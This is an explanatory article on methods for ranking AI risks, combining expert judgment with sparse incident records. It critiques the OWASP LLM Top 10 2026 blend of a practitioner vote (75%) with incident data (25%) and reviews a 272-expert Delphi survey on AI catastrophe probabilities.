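# How to combine expert judgment with sparse incident data when ranking AI risks

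## The two sources and the three ways of combining them

Ranking AI risks means ordering the ways AI systems can fail by importance, so that money for testing, repair and oversight goes first to the failures that matter most. Each way of failing is called a failure mode, such as a chatbot leaking a customer's data or a driving system misjudging a cyclist. People who make these rankings can draw on two sources, the judgment of experts and the record of past failures. For most AI failure modes, that record is short and uneven.

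Expert judgment and incident data can rank the same risks very differently. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compared expert and incident rankings of twenty candidates for a catalogue of language-model risks from OWASP, a software-security organisation. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that the model reads, came first with the experts and twelfth by incidents. Misinformation came thirteenth with the experts and second by incidents. Persistent memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false material in what an assistant stores between sessions, came fourth with the experts but had almost no incidents. A company that could afford defences against only five of the twenty risks this year would cover memory poisoning and leave out misinformation if it followed the experts, and do the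 reverse if it followed the incident data.

### Expert elicitation and incident records

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2013) defines expert elicitation as a systematic process for turning expert judgments about uncertain quantities into numbers, typically probabilities. Casually asking a colleague which risk worries her most doesn't qualify. The agency has used elicitation since the late 1970s, mostly for air pollution. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, stresses that the judgments should be carefully reasoned and that they often take the form of probability distributions. An expert who estimates that an AI failure happens about once in ten years of operation therefore also gives a low figure, a high figure, and the probability that the true value lies outside them. The wider her range, the more incident data can later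 shift her estimate.

The practice grew out of decision theory in the 1950s as a way to estimate values that nobody could measure, or that nobody could measure in time. In 2003 the American Bar Association warned, in comments quoted in an EPA white paper, that where the underlying science is very uncertain, guesses expressed as probabilities risk a "false sense of precision". The white paper also cites the National Academy of Sciences, which held in 1994 that no rule can make either objective or subjective probability estimates always preferable. Morgan worries more narrowly that people will treat elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science. That temptation is real for AI, where a panel takes a few days and a proper measurement programme may take years.

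Experts also err in predictable ways. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points to the availability heuristic, which leads people to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, so one notorious failure can push a whole class of failures up the ranking. The paper's recommended remedies include training in probability estimates, panels with varied backgrounds, and formal protocols such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of one another's reasons between rounds.

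An incident record is a collection of reported failures, with what is known about their number, kind and harm. Incidents are hard to count, even though a record of them looks more solid than opinion. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, so it includes allegations and near misses as well as confirmed injuries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that uses news articles and has a four-day processing window. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that articles about an incident often appear months or years after it, so the OECD monitor probably splits single incidents across several entries. The AI Incident Database sometimes does the opposite, filing several closely related events under one title.

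### From counts to expected harm

Even a perfect incident count is a poor measure of danger until it is divided by exposure, the amount of use over which incidents could have occurred. For AI, exposure might be measured in conversations, miles driven or system-years (one system operating for one year). The rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure. Suppose failure mode A has produced 10 incidents in 100 system-years, and failure mode B has produced 20 in 1,000. B has twice as many incidents, but A's rate is 0.1 per system-year and B's is 0.02, so A happens five times as often in any one system.

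Crash reports for automated vehicles have this problem. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, and its *Summary Report* (2022) covers the first 130. Waymo, Transdev and Cruise had reported the most. The order did not require companies to say how many vehicles they operated or how far those vehicles had driven, so nobody could tell from the counts whether these three companies' vehicles drove worse than their competitors' or just drove more.

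Then there is severity, the harm that an incident does if it occurs. Companies reported no injuries in 108 of the crashes in NHTSA's data and serious injuries in one, and a bare count treats them all alike. Multiplying rate by severity gives expected harm, the average harm to expect per unit of exposure. If an incident of type A costs $10,000 and one of type B costs $200,000, the example comes out like this:

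| Failure mode | Incidents | System-years | Rate per system-year | Harm per incident | Expected harm per system-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| B | 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 | $200,000 | $4,000 |

B ranks higher than A by count and by expected harm, but A ranks higher by rate. Ranking by count gave the right order here only by luck. It would have given the wrong order if B's severity had been $20,000.

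Expected harm is the quantity to rank by because it puts frequent nuisances and rare disasters on one scale. It also fits the usual meaning of risk in safety engineering. Touzet and colleagues take their definition from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. They trace a fuller version to the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described risk as a scenario together with its likelihood and consequences.

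Some of the apparent disagreement between experts and incident counts may arise because they measure different things. An expert who votes a failure mode "most important" has probably considered its severity, and perhaps made a guess about next year, while an incident count doesn't include severity. The two rankings can differ by ten places even when the expert's estimate of how often the failure occurs matches the database exactly. Before combining the sources, an analyst should ask the experts for the rate and the severity separately, and compare their rates with those in the record.

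An average can also hide the outcomes people most want to avoid. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion-dollar loss has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $1,000, but few boards or regulators would treat them the same. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with firm requirements about events they consider unacceptable. Expected harm can be used to rank spending priorities, but it doesn't settle which failures a society should refuse to risk.

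### Three methods

A prior is an analyst's probability distribution for a quantity before taking the data into account, and a posterior is the distribution afterwards. Suppose a panel's best estimate for a failure is one incident in ten system-years, with rates as high as one in six or as low as one in twenty still plausible. A company then runs the system for 50 system-years and sees one incident. It should have seen about eight at a rate of one in six, which now looks very doubtful, but only two or three at one in twenty, which is close to what it saw. The posterior therefore gives more weight to the lower rates, but its best estimate stays above the observed one in fifty because the count could easily have been two or three by chance.

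A *fixed-weight blend* is a weighted average of an expert signal and an incident signal. The analyst chooses the weights in advance, for example three quarters for the expert signal and one quarter for the incident signal, and they stay the same however much data there is.

*Performance weighting* gives more weight to experts who score well on calibration questions, which are questions from their own field whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The analyst then combines the panel's probability distributions, usually by taking their weighted average, called a linear pool. The alternative is to give all experts equal weight.

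*Bayesian updating* treats the expert judgment as a prior and revises it using the incidents and the exposure. The posterior stays close to the experts' judgment when exposure is low and moves towards the incident record as exposure grows.

These methods are easy to confuse because all three involve experts and weights. A fixed-weight blend assigns fixed weights to expert judgment and the incident record. Performance weighting assigns weights to individual experts and need not use the incident record for the failure in question. Bayesian updating also weights expert judgment against the incident record, but the amount of data determines the weights.

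To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose three experts estimate a failure's rate at 0.04, 0.08 and 0.18 incidents per system-year. With equal weights, the panel's estimate is 0.1. If calibration questions show that the expert who said 0.04 is by far the most accurate, the analyst might give her 80% of the weight and the other two 10% each. The estimate then drops to 0.058, without any data on incidents of this kind. The observed rate in the incident record is 0.02, based on 1 incident in 50 system-years in one version of the example and 100 incidents in 5,000 system-years in the other. The Bayesian rows of the table use an assumed prior strength of 100 system-years, meaning that the expert prior counts as much as 100 system-years of observation.

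| Estimate (incidents per system-year) | 1 incident in 50 system-years | 100 incidents in 5,000 system-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record alone | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Panel alone, equal weights | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Panel alone, performance weights | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Fixed-weight blend, 75% equal-weight panel and 25% record | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Bayesian updating from the equal-weight panel | 0.073 | 0.022 |
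| Bayesian updating from the performance-weighted panel | 0.045 | 0.021 |

The blend gives 0.080 in both columns, although the record on the right is a hundred times as long. Updating gives nearly the same answer as the blend when the record is short, and nearly the record's own rate when it is long. The bottom two rows also show that scoring experts is more useful when the record is short. With 50 system-years of data, the choice of expert weights moves the final estimate from 0.073 to 0.045, but with 5,000 it hardly changes the estimate.

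Those two rows differ only in their prior. In the last row, performance weights build the prior and incidents then update it. Published work already uses this two-stage approach. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) pools experts' estimates of how well a security control works, once with equal weights and once with weights from the experts' ratings of their own expertise. It uses a deliberately cautious value until observations narrow the posterior. Self-ratings are a weak substitute for measured accuracy, and the paper acknowledges that its arithmetic on them is not strictly valid. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) considers weights from calibration questions for the same purpose, but questions whether accuracy on them carries over to other quantities. Experts can also meet and agree on one distribution for the prior, as in the SHELF protocol,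 which *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) compares with performance weighting.

An analyst could equally well use a performance-weighted panel in a fixed-weight blend. The blend and the update are the true alternatives, because each is a way to decide how much the incident record should count.

The best argument for fixed weights is that even a long incident record can be unreliable. Lambros and Wilson defend a low fixed weight for incidents partly because public databases miss incidents unevenly. If companies hide nine failures in ten, an analyst who updates on 5,000 system-years of reports will confidently estimate a rate ten times too low. Updating can allow for this through the reporting probability, the chance that an incident appears in the record. But estimating that probability often requires expert judgment again. A fixed weight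 avoids the extra estimate, though it also discounts good data as heavily as bad data.

### Sparse data and the older fields

Data can be sparse because few events have occurred. With two incidents in 100 system-years, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2 to 7 per 100 system-years, a thirtyfold range. A failure mode with one incident and another with three could easily swap ranks after another year.

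Sparse data can also mean little exposure, and a count of zero doesn't show how much exposure there was. Zero incidents in 1,000 system-years is useful evidence, because a true rate above 0.003 per system-year would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that result. Zero incidents in 10 system-years casts similar doubt only on rates above 0.3, and with no system-years there is no evidence of safety. A fixed-weight blend can mislead badly when there is no exposure. If the analyst enters the missing rate as zero, the blend in the table cuts the experts' estimate from 0.1 to 0.075 without any data to support the change. Bayesian updating leaves the estimate at 0.1.

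New failure modes are the extreme case, because exposure starts only when the technology does. Attackers could not poison an assistant's memory, for example, until assistants had memory. Lambros and Wilson attribute the near-empty record for memory poisoning to its novelty, and argue that expert judgment should outweigh incident counts for threats of this kind. Old exposure may also be a poor guide to new exposure. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where attackers learn from a hundred failed attempts when designing the next, so a long run of blocked attacks is weaker evidence about the future than an equally long run of, say, sound welds.

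Nuclear, volcanic and seismic risk are the fields to learn from because analysts there have worked with rare events and thin records for decades, and have formally elicited expert judgment for much of that time. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) describes nuclear-safety work in the 1990s with the European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and elicitations that supported decisions through the 1995–2018 eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. The more recent panels it lists include ones on volcanic hazards around Vesuvius, earthquake hazard in Canterbury, New Zealand, and tectonic hazards to nuclear-waste sites in Japan.

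Some of these judgments have since been checked against outcomes, such as whether a volcano erupted within the forecast period, which failures of pumps and valves plant operators logged, and how hard instruments showed the ground shook. Few AI forecasts are old enough for such a test. Analysts of AI risk must also decide how much of an old model's exposure still counts for its replacement, a problem that the older fields mostly avoid. A developer may replace an AI model within months, whereas a type of valve can stay in service for decades while its record builds up.

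## The OWASP list of language-model risks: votes and incidents blended 75 to 25

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the security risks of software built on large language models (LLMs). Companies use it to decide which risks to guard against, test for or audit. Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgment. The 2026 edition, published in August, ranks risks by a weighted average of a practitioner vote (75%) and a ranking drawn from public incident records (25%).

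Lambros and Wilson, who co-led the project, ran the incident analysis and published their labels and code. Their paper is separate from the official document, and they call it exploratory. Wilson is also chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems...*).

### The vote and the records

About 29 practitioners scored each candidate risk for importance, and the scores gave each risk a median rank. The 20 candidates were the ten risks on the 2025 list, six new ones, and four narrower risks that the working group folded into one of the ten. The expert numbers in the blend come from those 29 or so practitioners. In a press release, OWASP (2026) credits "hundreds of AI security experts" with contributing to the edition, which may be true of the text.

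The original snapshot held 7,714 records from four public sources, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to sort. Three databases of software vulnerabilities supplied 6,297 of these. The other 342 came from AIAAIC, a collection of AI harms and controversies whose entries mostly read like news summaries.

About 95% of the "incidents" in the corpus are entries from vulnerability databases. These databases list software flaws, which researchers may report even if no attacker ever uses them. The entries therefore reflect what security researchers look for and publish, which overlaps with what goes wrong in practice but isn't the same.

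### Sorting the records with language models

Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) independently assigned each record to one of the 20 candidates or to none. Their consensus was that 2,394 records matched no candidate, which left about 4,245 relevant to the ranking.

Lambros and Wilson describe the 2,394 discarded records as real AI harms that weren't caused by a flaw in a language model, such as facial recognition that misidentifies people. That can't be true of most of them. The harm collection has only 342 records, so at least 2,052 of those discarded came from the vulnerability databases. Lambros and Wilson's account of the sampling suggests another explanation. They searched those databases for AI-related keywords, which also pulled in software that had no language model in it.

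A human reviewer checked 323 classifications and labelled a reference set of 1,200 records to estimate the classifier's precision and recall. Precision is the share of records the classifier files under a risk that belong there, and recall is the share of records belonging there that it finds.

The classifier's precision, meaning the share of records it put in a category that belonged there, was 93% for both prompt injection and supply-chain risks. It was 31% for hidden context exposure, in which an attacker extracts the instructions and other material that an application gives its model but hides from the user. Attackers often do this to write a better injection, so the same record can fit both categories. Precision was lowest, at 13%, for vector and embedding weaknesses, which are flaws in the numerical indexes that models use to look up documents.

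All 323 checks used vulnerability records. Nobody measured precision on the harm records, so the analysis treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely for them. As an outside check, the analysis also classified 46 incidents that another OWASP group had collected and labelled, and matched 26% of that group's labels.

### Correcting the counts

Knowing precision and recall, an analyst can estimate how many records truly belong to a risk:

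true count = records filed × precision ÷ recall

Suppose the classifier assigns 100 records to a risk for which its precision is 13%, so only 13 belong there. If recall is 50%, those 13 are half of the true cases and the corrected count is 26, but if recall is 10%, the corrected count is 130.

Low precision therefore lowers the estimate and low recall raises it, so the corrected count exceeds the raw count only when recall is lower than precision. Lambros and Wilson write that the model makes "large upward corrections" where precision is low because many of the records counted there are misfiled, but misfiled records call for a downward correction. Elsewhere they describe the effect correctly, noting that a category with 30% precision "looks busy" because two thirds of its records belong somewhere else. The error may be only in the prose and not in the code. But a reader relying on the prose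 would conclude that hidden context exposure is more common than its count suggests, when 31% precision on its own means it is less than a third as common.

The full statistical model treats precision and recall as uncertain and carries that uncertainty into the estimated rates. It also uses a negative-binomial distribution for the counts. The simpler Poisson distribution assumes that counts vary about as much as those of independent random events, so a count expected to be 100 usually falls within about 10 of that. Vulnerability reports vary more because they arrive in bursts, for instance when one researcher audits a whole family of products. The negative-binomial distribution accounts for this with a second parameter, k, which makes the variance μ + μ²/k for an expected count μ. If k is 4, the typical deviation from an expected 100 is about 51, which rightly makes the estimated rates much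 less certain.

The weakest input is recall on the harm records. The authors had no measurement for 16 of the 20 candidates, so they assumed a recall of roughly 1%, using a Beta(1, 101) distribution. This puts 90% of the probability between about 0.05% and 2.9%, so dividing a count by recall multiplies it by anything from about 34 to almost 2,000. The authors call the assumption conservative, but it is conservative only about how well the classifier performs. Where a risk's evidence comes mainly from the harm collection, this guess affects the estimated rate more than the number of records does.

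### From rates to a spread of ranks

Since the rates are uncertain, the ranks are too. The model produces 16,000 draws, each a complete set of rates that is plausible given the data. Sorting the 20 risks by rate within one draw gives one possible ranking. A risk's positions across all the draws form its rank distribution. Sensitive information disclosure, such as a chatbot revealing customer records, ranks between about 1st and 6th in 90% of the draws, whereas prompt injection ranks anywhere between 4th and 18th. A published list that showed only "12th" for prompt injection would hide how uncertain its rank is.

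To make the blend, Lambros and Wilson pair each draw of rates with a draw of the expert ranking. They convert both to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a risk lies above or below the average, and combine them:

blended score = 0.75 × vote z-score + 0.25 × incident z-score

Sorting the blended scores gives a final ranking for that draw. A risk's P(top-3) is the share of draws in which it ranks in the top three. This is 0.99 for prompt injection and 0.95 for sensitive information disclosure.

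These figures account for uncertainty in the votes and the incident rates but not in the weights, which are 0.75 and 0.25 in every draw. So even 0.99 does not mean near-certainty about which risks matter most. According to the glossary, the vote's weight dominates P(top-3) when the two sources agree. For prompt injection they disagree, and the vote still outweighs the incident data in almost every draw.

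With z-scores, the quarter weight on incidents can also help a risk that is far more common than the others, but it does almost nothing to separate the rest. If five risks had invented rates of 100, 10, 8, 5 and 2, the first would have a z-score of about 2, and the others would fall between −0.4 and −0.6. The risk with a rate of 10 is five times as common as the one with a rate of 2, but it would gain only 0.05 over it in the blended score. Moving up one place in the vote would be worth 0.53, because votes enter as evenly spaced ranks. Taking logarithms of the rates first would spread them out, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

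Three risks are ranked by the vote alone: data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption (attackers running up huge computing bills). Nearly all of their incident records come from one type of source, so it was not possible to cross-check how many the classifier misses. Their doubtful rates still count towards the average and standard deviation used to calculate the other risks' z-scores.

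### Where the vote and the records disagree

Lambros and Wilson measure overall agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises near misses less than large ones. They get 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. They call this weak agreement, which is fair, but the interval is wide enough to include moderate agreement. A more precise estimate isn't possible with only seventeen risks, most of which have rank intervals spanning ten places or more.

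Five risks stand out. In more than 83% of the draws, the two sources put each of them in different thirds of the ranking.

| Risk | Rank by vote (90% interval) | Rank by records (90% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Exploitation of tool connections (MCP) | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
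| Weaponised use of LLMs | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard way to connect models to outside tools. Only prompt injection and misinformation have intervals that don't overlap. Memory poisoning's rank of 16th means little more than that it is probably not in the top five.

The official OWASP document attributes the low incident count for prompt injection to the work companies do to stop an attack they already know about. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

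This is plausible, but the corpus can't confirm it. A risk that nobody needed to defend against would also have a low count, and so would one whose incidents are filed under another heading. For example, if an attacker uses an injection to steal customer data, the classifier can file the record under the injection or the data theft, but not both. Logs of blocked attacks would help separate these explanations, since they would show many failed attempts if defences were strong.

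Even if the defence explanation is right, where prompt injection should rank depends on the decision being made. A company deciding whether to keep its existing defences needs to know how much harm there would be without them, and the vote may well be the better guide to that. If the company is instead choosing which defence to buy next, it needs to know how much harm still gets through, and a low incident count is relevant evidence even if it took a lot of effort to keep the count low.

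For misinformation, Lambros and Wilson point to the many cases of deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation in the harm collection. They add that many of these cases involve harm from an AI system but no weakness in an LLM, and that a political deepfake could equally count as misinformation, weaponised use or an attack through images. They put the probability that the vote and the records disagree on misinformation at 99%, but warn that this probability doesn't measure how underrated the risk is.

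The official document draws a bolder conclusion. According to passages quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by a company that sells security testing, model outputs now trigger tools and decisions, so a wrong answer becomes a wrong action, and this happens more often than voters assumed. That may be true, but the analysis reports finding deepfakes, and a deepfake of a politician is not evidence that coding assistants act on their own mistakes.

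Lambros and Wilson attribute memory poisoning's near-empty record to its novelty, and they give the same explanation for the exploitation of tool connections. It is the most convincing of their explanations. Without a count of the systems at risk, a rank of 16th isn't evidence of safety.

Their explanation for the 863 records of weaponised use is weaker. They attribute the count to a broad definition that includes disinformation and deepfakes. But at most 342 records across all categories came from the harm collection, so at least 521 of the 863 must have come from vulnerability databases, which list software flaws. Either the classifier misfiled many of these or the category covers much besides deepfakes.

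### The published order

The published list follows the blend. Its ten places and their 2025 positions, as Invicti reports them, line up with the three tiers in Lambros and Wilson like this:

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | Tier in the analysis | Placed by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Leading pair | Vote and records |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Leading pair | Vote and records |
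| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Middle band | Vote and records |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Middle band | Vote and records |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Middle band | Vote alone |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Tail | Vote alone |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Tail | Vote and records |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Tail | Vote and records |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Tail | Vote alone |
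| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Tail | Vote and records |

Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. Improper output handling means passing a model's output to other software without checking it.

The tiers are a more accurate summary than the numbers. The order of the leading pair depends on the blending method. The z-score blend puts prompt injection first, but a simpler blend that averages ranks puts sensitive information disclosure first. In the tail, unbounded consumption reaches the top five in about a third of the draws, and each of the other four does so in fewer than one in twenty. Lambros and Wilson decline to order those four because the draws don't separate them, although the published list numbers them.

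Unbounded consumption rose four places, the biggest climb on the list, but the vote alone set its rank, so incident records did not directly contribute. The experts ranked persistent memory poisoning fourth, yet it has no entry of its own because the working group kept all six new candidates off the published ten. That decision mattered more for memory poisoning than any choice of weights, though Invicti reports that the prompt-injection entry now covers memory.

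### The case for three quarters

According to ReversingLabs, a software-security company, the project's leaders gave two reasons for the weighting: the list is a consensus product, so consensus should count most, and one noisy year of data shouldn't outweigh practitioners' collective judgment. Lambros and Wilson also cite the uneven gaps in public databases and the weak agreement between the records and the vote. In their view, a 25% weight for incidents is enough for a large gap between the sources to move a risk by a tier, but too little for one flawed dataset to reshape the list.

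The appeal to consensus explains what kind of list OWASP wants to publish, but it doesn't show that the vote is more accurate. Noise isn't a good reason to give the incident data a low weight either, because the draws already allow for it. Where the data are thin, a risk's incident rank varies widely from one draw to the next, so a flat discount counts the same noise twice. Weak agreement between the two sources shows that at least one is wrong but not which, so it counts equally against both.

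Bias in the records is the remaining reason to give incident data a low weight. It is a serious reason, but it supports a low weight where the bias is bad and a higher one where it is mild. OWASP's rule gives incident data the same 25% weight for supply-chain risks, where precision is 93%, and for hidden context exposure, where it is 31%. The only exceptions are the three risks placed by the vote alone, where incident data get no weight.

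Nobody estimated the 0.75 weight from the past accuracy of either source. An analyst could have tried to, by taking an earlier vote and the records available at the time and finding which weight best predicted the following year's harm. But Wilson told ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first of three years with enough data to affect the decision, so such a test would have had little data to use. Until somebody runs one, the weight is a policy choice, and readers should see how other weights would change the ranking. The table below averages the median ranks of the five disputed risks under three weights, where a lower number means a higher place. It uses the simpler rank-averaging method, so the numbers aren't OWASP's own scores.

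| Risk | 75% vote | 50% vote | 25% vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 3.75 | 6.50 | 9.25 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 7.00 | 10.00 | 13.00 |
| Exploitation of tool connections | 9.25 | 11.50 | 13.75 |
| Misinformation | 10.25 | 7.50 | 4.75 |
| Weaponised use of LLMs | 14.75 | 12.50 | 10.25 |

Prompt injection ranks above misinformation if the vote gets more than about 45% of the weight, so that order is fairly safe for anyone who trusts the experts at least as much as the records. Memory poisoning ranks above misinformation only if the vote gets more than about 61%. A modest reduction from 75% would therefore reverse the order of those two, and nothing in the analysis supports choosing 75% over 60%.

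Voters scored importance, while the records give only frequency, and a better estimate of the weight wouldn't change that. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, draws a similar contrast between what practitioners worry about and what has caused harm. Even if both sources were perfectly accurate, a rare but ruinous risk would rank high in the vote, low in the records and somewhere in the middle of the blend, and that middle rank would reflect neither its importance nor its frequency. Converting both to z-scores makes the numbers comparable in size, but they still measure different things. Separate survey questions about frequency and severity would have avoided the problem.

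### What the robustness test covers

Lambros and Wilson also tested whether a better classifier would change the result. Before running the test, they decided that an alternative model had to beat their baseline classifier on balanced accuracy and pass a significance test. Balanced accuracy averages recall across categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The baseline scored 0.863, while four alternatives scored between 0.691 and 0.744, so none met the requirement.

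They then compared the baseline's ranking of risks by frequency with the ranking implied by the human labels and found a Spearman correlation of 0.918, where 1 means the two orders match exactly. No rival classifier did clearly better on this measure either. They conclude that the expert ranking is "robust" because neither the rival classifiers nor the human labels changed it.

The choice of classifier could not have affected the expert ranking, which comes from the survey. The test supports only the claim that the *incident* ranking stays much the same when a different model sorts the same records. That is useful, but if the databases miss most memory-poisoning attacks, such attacks will look rare whichever classifier is used.

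The four comparison models weren't very independent or very strong. Three appear to be the models that had voted on the corpus labels. All four date from 2024 or 2025, and the much stronger models of 2026 might sort the records differently. It is also unclear which classifier was the baseline. The paper says that the baseline never marks a record as out of scope, but also that the models' consensus put 2,394 records there. The baseline and the consensus can hardly be the same classifier, and it matters which one supplied the counts.

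Lambros and Wilson call a problem with the human labels their central limitation. A single reviewer, the project's author, labelled all 1,200 reference records, and the project used the same records both to calibrate the classifier and to test it. The reviewer first labelled each record without seeing the models' votes, then saw the votes and made a final decision. The blind labels disagreed with the models' consensus 75% of the time, but the final labels did so for only 553 records, or 46%. If the 75% applies to the whole set, the reviewer dropped about 350 disagreements after seeing the votes. Some of those changes surely corrected mistakes, but others may have been deference to the models, and with one reviewer there is no way to tell. Lambros and Wilson attribute the high disagreement to ambiguous categories, and list a second independent reviewer and an outside statistical review as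 future work.

### OWASP's older rule for web applications

OWASP has ranked the risks of ordinary web applications for much longer, and it gives data the larger role in that ranking. The current edition, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), chooses eight of its ten categories from data and two from a survey of practitioners. OWASP says it reserves places for the survey because test data reflect the past. Researchers have to discover a weakness, devise a test for it and then automate the test, so years may pass before results show up at scale. Some weaknesses may never be testable.

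Another difference is that the data measure prevalence, not just counts, whereas the LLM analysis has no comparable figure for how many applications were at risk. Security companies and other contributors reported how many applications they had tested and how many had at least one instance of each weakness, for more than 2.8 million applications in total. An application with 4,000 instances counts the same as one with four, so a single badly written program can't dominate the figures.

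The web project accounts for severity separately, using average scores for exploitability and technical impact from about 175,000 vulnerability records. OWASP calls this "the other half of the risk equation". These scores help explain why cryptographic failures, which appeared in 3.80% of applications on average, rank fourth, behind broken access control (3.73%) in first place and security misconfiguration (3.00%) in second.

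The places filled by survey allow the list to include risks that the data doesn't capture. Logging and alerting failures, which leave a company unaware of an ongoing attack, are on the list because respondents voted for them. Software supply-chain failures rank third. They had the fewest occurrences of any category but the highest average exploit and impact scores, and respondents overwhelmingly voted them a top concern. The technology company Kapernikov puts the number of survey respondents at 221, more than seven times as many as for the LLM list.

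Reserving places for risks chosen by survey handles blind spots in the data better than blending votes and records for every risk. Under the web rule, a risk with no usable data can enter on expert judgment alone, and votes don't change the rank of a risk with good data. The same rule would put misinformation near the top of the LLM list. Prompt injection, which ranks 12th by incident records, would need one of the two survey places and would certainly get it, and the other might well go to memory poisoning.

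But the rule needs good data to fill the other eight places, and the LLM corpus isn't good enough yet. Filling eight places from it would give the deepfake records and the assumed 1% recall far more influence than they have now. Before adopting the web project's rule, the LLM project would need the kind of data the web project has, with testers reporting how many LLM applications they had examined and how many had each weakness.

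## AI expert panels that use no incident counts: a 272-expert survey and models of cyber risk

For risks such as AI-designed weapons or extreme concentration of power, there is no data comparable to OWASP's on 2.8 million tested web applications, so anyone who ranks them has to rely mostly on what experts expect. One recent project asked a large panel to judge whole risks directly, while another broke cyberattacks into steps and asked a few specialists about each step.

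### What 272 experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 AI experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey had rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the five years to September 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. Unlike OWASP's voters, who scored importance, these experts gave probabilities for outcomes with stated thresholds, so their forecasts could in principle be proved wrong.

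Experts rated only the risks they said they knew, so the number of raters ran from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The study reports the average of their distributions, which is a linear pool with equal weights. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity if governments and companies add no new AI-specific safeguards:

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity (1–5) | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
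| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through skills such as deception or cyber-offence, whether by misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing to deploy AI before it is safe.

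All five intervals include every value from 16.9% to 18.1%, but two risks can differ even when their intervals overlap. If the five groups of raters were independent, the 8.7-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information would have a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 15 points, so it probably isn't due to chance. The 4.9-point gap between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics would have an interval of about −2 to 12. This check is rough because many experts rated several risks. It supports ranking false information below dangerous capabilities and, just barely, below weapons and cyberattacks, but it doesn't support any order among the other four risks.

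Mean severity is also a poor guide to expected harm. The steps from minor to substantial and from severe to catastrophic count equally in the mean, although each level can be a hundred times as costly as the one below. Suppose one risk is certain to cause $1 billion in losses (severe), while another has an even chance of causing $10 million (substantial) or $200 billion (catastrophic). Both have a mean severity of 4, but the expected loss from the second is about a hundred times as large. The choice of measure also affects the published order. AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's had about a 17% probability of catastrophe, well above false information, but were not in the top five by mean severity.

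### What the percentages measure

The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts. They don't allow for the possibility that AI experts as a group are wrong. Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's public summary, drops this caveat in a headline stating that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe.

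Those 18 figures are hard to believe together. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by September 2030 would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion, because catastrophes would probably be correlated and the survey didn't ask for the combined probability. The categories also overlap, since an AI-designed bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Asking for the combined probability would still have been useful, because an expert who found 85% absurd might have lowered some of the separate figures.

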